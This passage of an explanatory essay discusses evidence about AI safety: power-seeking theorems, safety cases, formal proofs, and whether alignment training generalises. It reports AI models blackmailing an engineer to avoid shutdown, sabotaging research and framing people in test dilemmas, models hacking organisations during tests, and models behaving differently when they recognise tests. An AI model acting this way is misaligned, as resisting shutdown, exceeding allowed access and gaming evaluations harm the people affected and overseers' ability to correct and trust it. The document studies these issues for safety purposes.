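A few researchers have tried to support premise 3 mathematically. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), by Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues. They studied simplified worlds with a finite number of states, in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

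Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, somebody switches it off for good. If it goes right, it can choose room A or room B and stay there forever. The agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, so only where it ends up matters. There are six ways to rank "off", A and B from best to worst, and "off" comes first in two of them. In the other four, going right is optimal. With a thousand rooms on the right instead of two, "off" would come first in only one ranking out of every 1,001.

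The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes "off" the best place to end up, exchanging the rewards of "off" and room A produces a function that makes A the best place. This pairs each function that favours switching off with a different one that favours going right, so the first group can't outnumber the second. Turner and colleagues extended this reasoning to every world of this type in which the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other.

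"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as, roughly, the best result an agent can get from it, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose an agent can either shut down or go on to choose between two rooms. If each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, shutting down gives 1/2 on average, while choosing between the rooms gives 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. So going on usually gives a higher reward, and it also leads to more power. By the same reasoning, most reward functions make it optimal for the player in Pac-Man to stay alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's actual scoring.

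Turner and colleagues suggested that a real-world intelligent agent that maximised its average reward would generally prevent people from switching it off if it could. The theorem supports this only together with several bridging premises, including that training produces a near-optimal policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, but expected the main conclusions to apply to them anyway. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Turner has since argued that trained systems don't optimise reward at all. Rewards during training change how a system behaves, as biscuits change how a dog behaves, but the resulting system need not be trying to maximise reward.

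Another bridging premise is that we can learn which reward functions to expect by counting them. Developers don't pick a ranking at random. If they make "off" the best state whenever someone presses a button, the optimal agent lets them switch it off, and the theorem is still true. Turner and colleagues raised this point themselves, and added that good reward functions may be hard to specify.

The count also depends on how we describe the world. If we distinguish three ways of being off, for example with a red, green or blue light showing, and the agent can choose among them, going left is optimal in three-fifths of the rankings. The mathematics doesn't determine which description of a real data centre is right. Finally, power in this sense means having options, and the proof doesn't show that an agent with more options leaves people with fewer.

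Later work has extended and criticised these results. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved a similar tendency for a broad class of decision-makers whose goals can vary. David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to using the leading theorems as evidence about real AI. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks it may not predict much, because we often can't say which of an agent's options gives it the most power unless we already know something about its goals. He thinks the claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the case that worries people most.

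The points above are not objections to the swapping argument. People can accept every line of its proof and still disagree about what it means for a system that someone might build, as they can with the security proofs for ML-KEM.

### Two ways to misuse the regress

Inductivists hold that every deduction ultimately rests on induction. If they are right, someone might conclude that a theory about future AI is at best an indirect extrapolation, so we may as well extrapolate directly from how AI systems behave now.

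If Bankman really multiplied money by 1.2 every year, $1 million would become about $500 trillion in 110 years, which is more than the whole world economy produces in a year. So we can tell that the trend can't continue indefinitely without knowing anything about his character. An inductivist may insist that our trust in multiplication also comes from experience. But that experience includes every sum anyone has ever checked, while our trust in Bankman's returns comes from a few years of payments to selected customers. Two conclusions can both rest on induction and have very different amounts of evidence. The trend-follower does have one advantage, because a short inference offers fewer opportunities for mistakes than a long one.

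The Epistemologist's point that we never observe "if X, then Y" doesn't make all extrapolations equally doubtful. The assumption that electrons will keep their mass has far better support than the assumption that Bankman will keep paying, though we have observed neither. The opposite misuse of the point is to argue, as a person who expects a takeover might, that extrapolation is as theoretical as anything else, so observations of well-behaved AI models can't count against their theory. Someone who predicts that the electron's mass will double next week can't defend the prediction by pointing out that physicists also go beyond their data.

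In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the Scientist remarks that the person with the most complicated reasoning can't always be right either, and the Epistemologist answers that people have to argue about how the world probably is. People who expect an AI takeover have a much better argument than the crank, since power is useful for many purposes and a deceptive system would have a reason to behave well at first. But they still need evidence that training will produce a system with such purposes, and they have to explain the evidence we already have, including the behaviour of existing models.

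## What proofs and tests can show about AI systems in untested situations

A company about to release an AI model has to judge how the model will behave in situations nobody has tested, which is a smaller version of the dispute about superintelligence. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long made similar judgments, and they set out their reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI companies have begun to write safety cases too.

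### The standard of reasoning

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how much confidence such an argument can warrant when it is about one of the most advanced AI models. Barrett and colleagues apply a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for other safety-critical systems. The method requires every deductive step to be valid and every inductive step to reach a threshold of probability or credibility set in advance. Barrett and colleagues call an argument that meets this standard "sound". This is more lenient than the usual meaning, because an inductive step can pass its threshold and still have a false conclusion.

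The deductive steps can use only two rules, so that each step is easy to check. One is modus ponens, and the other lets us infer "A and B" from A and B separately.

In their main example, a company wants to show that if criminals use its model for a new type of cyberattack, it will notice and take the model offline within seven days. It argues that its monitoring will detect the attack within one day, and that it will revise its safety case within five more days and then switch the model off within another. These add up to seven days only if each stage begins as soon as the previous one ends, so Barrett and colleagues add that as an explicit premise. Deductivists repair the argument about black ravens similarly, but here the repair has a practical use, because reviewers can see an assumption they should check.

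Reviewers can also attack the evidence. A successful drill may show that staff can switch the model off in a day, but executives might hesitate if a shutdown would cost the company a lot of money. The developers then have to answer the objection, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the remaining risk. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to look for such objections, since developers have a motive to conclude that their own system is safe.

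Barrett and colleagues calculate overall confidence in two ways, by multiplying the probabilities of all the components and by adding up the doubts about them. The argument about the seven days has seven components, counting the assumptions behind each piece of evidence. If each is 90% likely, multiplying gives 48%, and adding up the doubts gives a minimum of 30%. For either method to give 95%, each component has to be about 99.3% likely. They think it would be extremely difficult to be that sure of claims about what executives will do, and these seven components are a small part of a full safety case.

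Bloomfield and Rushby don't put much trust in the totals either. The components may not be independent, since several of them may depend on the same team and budget. A careful safety case that states all its assumptions also gets a lower score than a careless one that leaves half of them out. They therefore recommend using the numbers mainly to compare versions of an argument and find its weakest parts, which seems right.

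To estimate the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues experimented with a panel of 50 copies of a small language model, each playing a different expert. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than the users of a forecasting website. When they asked it about weaknesses in a safety case, its answers varied little from one run to the next. That consistency isn't very reassuring, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

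### Five kinds of reasoning in one argument

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and concluded that no single kind of reasoning is enough for AI. Traditional safety cases could rely mostly on deduction, because engineers knew what each part of an aircraft was supposed to do. Developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. Lee and colleagues distinguish five kinds of reasoning, with examples like these:

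| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Deductive | The system has no access to outside networks, so it can't send data out. |
| Inductive | The new model does at least as well on safety tests as two earlier models that people have used safely for a year, so it is safe too. |
| Abductive | A system keeps crashing. Engineers consider three causes, find a memory leak and repair it, and the crashes stop. |
| Statistical | The estimated risk score is 0.18, which is below the permitted 0.25. |
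| Analogical | A diagnostic tool differs only in its interface from one that hospitals have used safely for two years, so it is safe. |

Lee and colleagues want developers to declare which kind of reasoning supports each claim, and under what conditions that reasoning works. This is good advice because analogies and proofs fail in different ways. But the labels can mislead. One of their examples of deduction concludes that a document-evaluation system is safe because it passes checks on its policies, testing, controls and monitoring. This follows only if we add the premise that *every* system that passes those checks is safe. One of the checks is a set of tests that the system passed more than 95% of the time, so most of the argument's support is inductive.

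The deductive example in the table is valid, but its premise can be false. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a case from August 2026 in which Meta's Muse model hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Meta said a "misconfiguration" had given the model access to the internet.

### A small safety case

Suppose a shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds and is worried that it will pay customers who aren't owed anything. For refunds over €100, the shop argues:

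1. In 3,000 tests with improper requests, the agent always passed the request to a member of staff instead of paying. So in use it will pass on at least 99.9% of improper requests. (**Inductive.**)
2. In 600 trials, staff refused every improper request. So in use they will refuse at least 99.5% of those they see. (**Inductive.**)
3. If staff see a request, the software pays it only if they approve. So, given 1 and 2, the shop will pay at most 0.6% of improper requests. (**Deductive.**)

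The percentages come from a standard calculation. If the agent failed on 0.1% of improper requests, it would have only a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and the same is true of a 0.5% failure rate and 600 trials. This method sets the limit on a failure rate too low at most 5% of the time. Adding the 5% for each limit, at least one of the two is too low at most 10% of the time.

Now suppose customers start using their own AI agents, which make thousands of requests and learn from every refusal. All the tests used requests written by people. The shop's agent might accept a false claim that a manager has already approved the refund, and staff who dealt with 20 requests a day in the trials might approve requests without checking them properly when they get 2,000. If the shop's agent now pays 10% of improper requests directly, and staff approve 5% of the rest, the shop pays 14.5% of all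 improper requests.

Both inductive steps have failed because they assumed that conditions in use would resemble conditions in the tests. The deductive step is still valid, but it starts from two success rates that are no longer correct. The same arithmetic with the new rates gives 14.5%.

More tests of the old kind wouldn't have helped. If the agent had passed 30,000 of them, the shop could have lowered its upper bound on the agent's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, but only for requests like those in the tests. The shop could also have narrowed its claim to say that the agent is safe when the customers are people. That claim would still be true, but it wouldn't help the shop decide what to do about the AI customers.

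### Proofs about a model of the world

A proof can cover infinitely many cases that nobody has checked. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a framework for proving that an AI system is safe. The framework requires a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a precise specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that, according to the model, the AI meets the specification.

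For example, an AI might control the valve that fills a chemical tank, which must never contain more than 100 cm of liquid. According to the world model, the level rises by at most 2 cm a minute, and the valve takes at most two minutes to close. Engineers add a device that closes the valve when the level reaches 95 cm, whatever the AI does. The level can then rise by at most another 4 cm, to 99 cm, so it can't exceed the limit. This proof doesn't depend on the AI's motives or on how it behaved in tests, as long as the AI can't interfere with the device.

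But the proof is about the model. If a faulty pipe lets in liquid from another tank and the level rises by 4 cm a minute, the level in the real tank can reach 103 cm. Every step of the proof would still be valid, but the premise that the level never rises faster than 2 cm a minute would be false. The engineers based that premise on measurements and experience with similar tanks, so it is inductive, and checking the proof by computer doesn't change that.

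Supporters of such proofs reply, with good reason, that engineers can use a more cautious model. If the device closes the valve at 90 cm, the proof works for any rate up to 5 cm a minute. The engineers still need evidence that the rate never exceeds 5 cm a minute, but that is much easier to establish than the exact rate. The drawback is that they can use less of the tank.

This approach is much harder to apply to an AI that writes emails, gives medical advice or does research. The world model would have to cover how people react to what the AI writes, and somebody would have to specify mathematically what counts as harm. Lee and colleagues value formal proofs for showing that controls such as network isolation work, but they say deductive reasoning needs stable premises and is rarely enough when a system's behaviour is probabilistic or emerges unexpectedly. They also require evidence that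 the model used in the proof matches the system that people build.

A defender can reply that the AI needs to operate only where the model is reliable. Lee and colleagues describe safety claims of this type, in which a system works within tested limits and stops, or hands over to a person, when it detects that it has left them. This would work well for the tank, where a sensor can measure how fast the level is rising. Barrett and colleagues point out that detection is harder with less familiar dangers, because developers can't be sure of detecting something if they don't know what it will look like.

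Since 2024, AI models have become much better at producing machine-checked proofs. One example is the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. This progress removes much of the worry that proofs about complicated systems would take too much work, but a better prover doesn't show whether a world model is accurate. Dalrymple has also become more optimistic for other reasons. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

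### Does good behaviour carry over?

For most AI systems, then, the evidence about untested situations comes from behaviour in tested ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where good behaviour didn't carry over. Anthropic had trained its Claude 4 models to behave well mostly on ordinary chats, which was enough while people mainly chatted with them. But when researchers gave the models tools and put them in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

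Kutasov and colleagues gave different kinds of extra training to copies of one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often each copy misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts of training are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
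| Examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more reasoning about ethics (about 30 million) | about 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning (about 85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice to users about the users' own dilemmas (3 million) | about 1% |

The last result is the most interesting because the training was so unlike the test. In the training examples a person asks the model for advice about a dilemma, but in the test the model itself faces a dilemma and can act. The reasons in the advice seem to have mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

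A separate automated audit covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit, and the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such dilemmas. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in other situations if developers trained it on something very similar to the test.

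Seven months later, Jack Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experiments, which showed that some training generalizes widely but the most obvious kind doesn't. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with smaller models from 2025, and they say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests don't detect.

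Later events support Lindsey's caution. KTVU reports that in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Rare faults are easy to miss in smaller sets of tests. A fault that appears once in 50,000 runs has about a 6% chance of showing up in 3,000 runs.

Knowing exactly what alignment training a model has had may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. The alignment training examples fit more than one set of values, just as the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 fits more than one rule.

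Inferences to future models are riskier still. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered most current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones. His colleague Jan Leike told the publication Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve. Small steps make each inference safer, but the risks accumulate if nobody checks along the way. If each new model has a 98% chance of being as well behaved as the one before, the chance that this holds for twenty models in a row is about 67%. Testing every model avoids relying on this chain of inferences, if the tests would reveal a fault.

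### Models that recognise tests

Tests may not reveal a fault if the model can tell it is being tested. Danaher discussed the extreme case, in which a hostile AI behaves well until it is too powerful to stop. But a model that isn't hostile might also behave differently in tests because it does whatever it thinks the testers want, as some drivers slow down only near speed cameras. The tests then sample how the model acts when it thinks someone is checking, but we want to know how it acts at other times.

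Tests can overstate misbehaviour as well as understate it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so tests like these can help to compare models even when they give the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

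Models' ability to recognise tests also makes progress harder to measure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, scores for misbehaviour in Anthropic's automated tests fall as its models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, warned that the models' growing awareness of tests complicates this result. The lower scores could mean that larger models behave better or that they are better at noticing tests.

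### What would make the inference stronger

Varied tests are worth more than repeated ones, and Barrett and colleagues give a formula that shows why. Let C be the claim that the shop's agent will pass on nearly all improper requests in use, and let E₁ and E₂ be the results of two sets of tests. Then

P(C|E₁ and E₂) / P(C|E₁) = P(E₂|C and E₁) / P(E₂|E₁).

The left side is how much the second result multiplies our confidence in C. It is large when, even after seeing the first result, we would expect the second if C is true but would otherwise find it surprising.

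Suppose that after the first tests we are 80% confident in C, and that if C is true the agent is certain to pass the second set as well. If C is false, the agent might still have a 95% chance of passing a second set that is nearly a copy of the first. The overall chance of passing, P(E₂|E₁), is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99, and a pass raises our confidence only to 0.8/0.99, or 81%. If the second set uses AI customers instead, the agent might have only a 30% chance of passing when C is false. P(E₂|E₁) is then 0.86, and a pass raises our confidence to 93%. Varying the tests helps less if the agent recognises both sets as tests, so the shop should also look at what the agent does in real use.

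Knowing why a system behaves well can show which differences between tested and untested situations matter. Suppose the shop confirms that its agent passes requests to staff because a fixed rule in the software compares the amount with €100. Then that step works the same whether the customer is a person or an AI. If the agent instead passes on requests that sound like the suspicious ones in its training, it could behave very differently with AI customers.

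Such a mechanism is much harder to establish in a neural network. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the dilemmas as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from science fiction and other texts. Two results support this explanation. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. When they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. They say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

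Researchers can also look inside the network, but they aren't close to a complete explanation of how it works. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and chose more practical goals. Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic, where his team now focuses on questions such as what a model was "thinking" when it did something it shouldn't have. These questions are becoming more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning.

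Predictions are more useful if people make them before seeing the results, when they can still fail, because almost any behaviour can be made to fit a theory afterwards. They are most informative when rival theories predict something different. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning, so they expected that teaching Claude the constitution would also help. It did, but they published this expectation together with the result, so outsiders can't give it as much weight as a prediction published beforehand.

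A current project comes closer to that. As thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team from the evaluation company Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI checking four claims that it has already announced:

- Training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during use inside the company.
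- Reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

The first three claims are about what has already happened, or what happens in tests. The fourth is about attempts that perhaps nobody has seen yet, so it is closer to what a company needs to know before it releases a model. Developers could publish similar predictions about how each new model will behave in situations unlike any they have tested, and then check them. A good record would be evidence that they can predict behaviour in new situations, which a long run of passed tests doesn't show. But the record would cover only models built so far.
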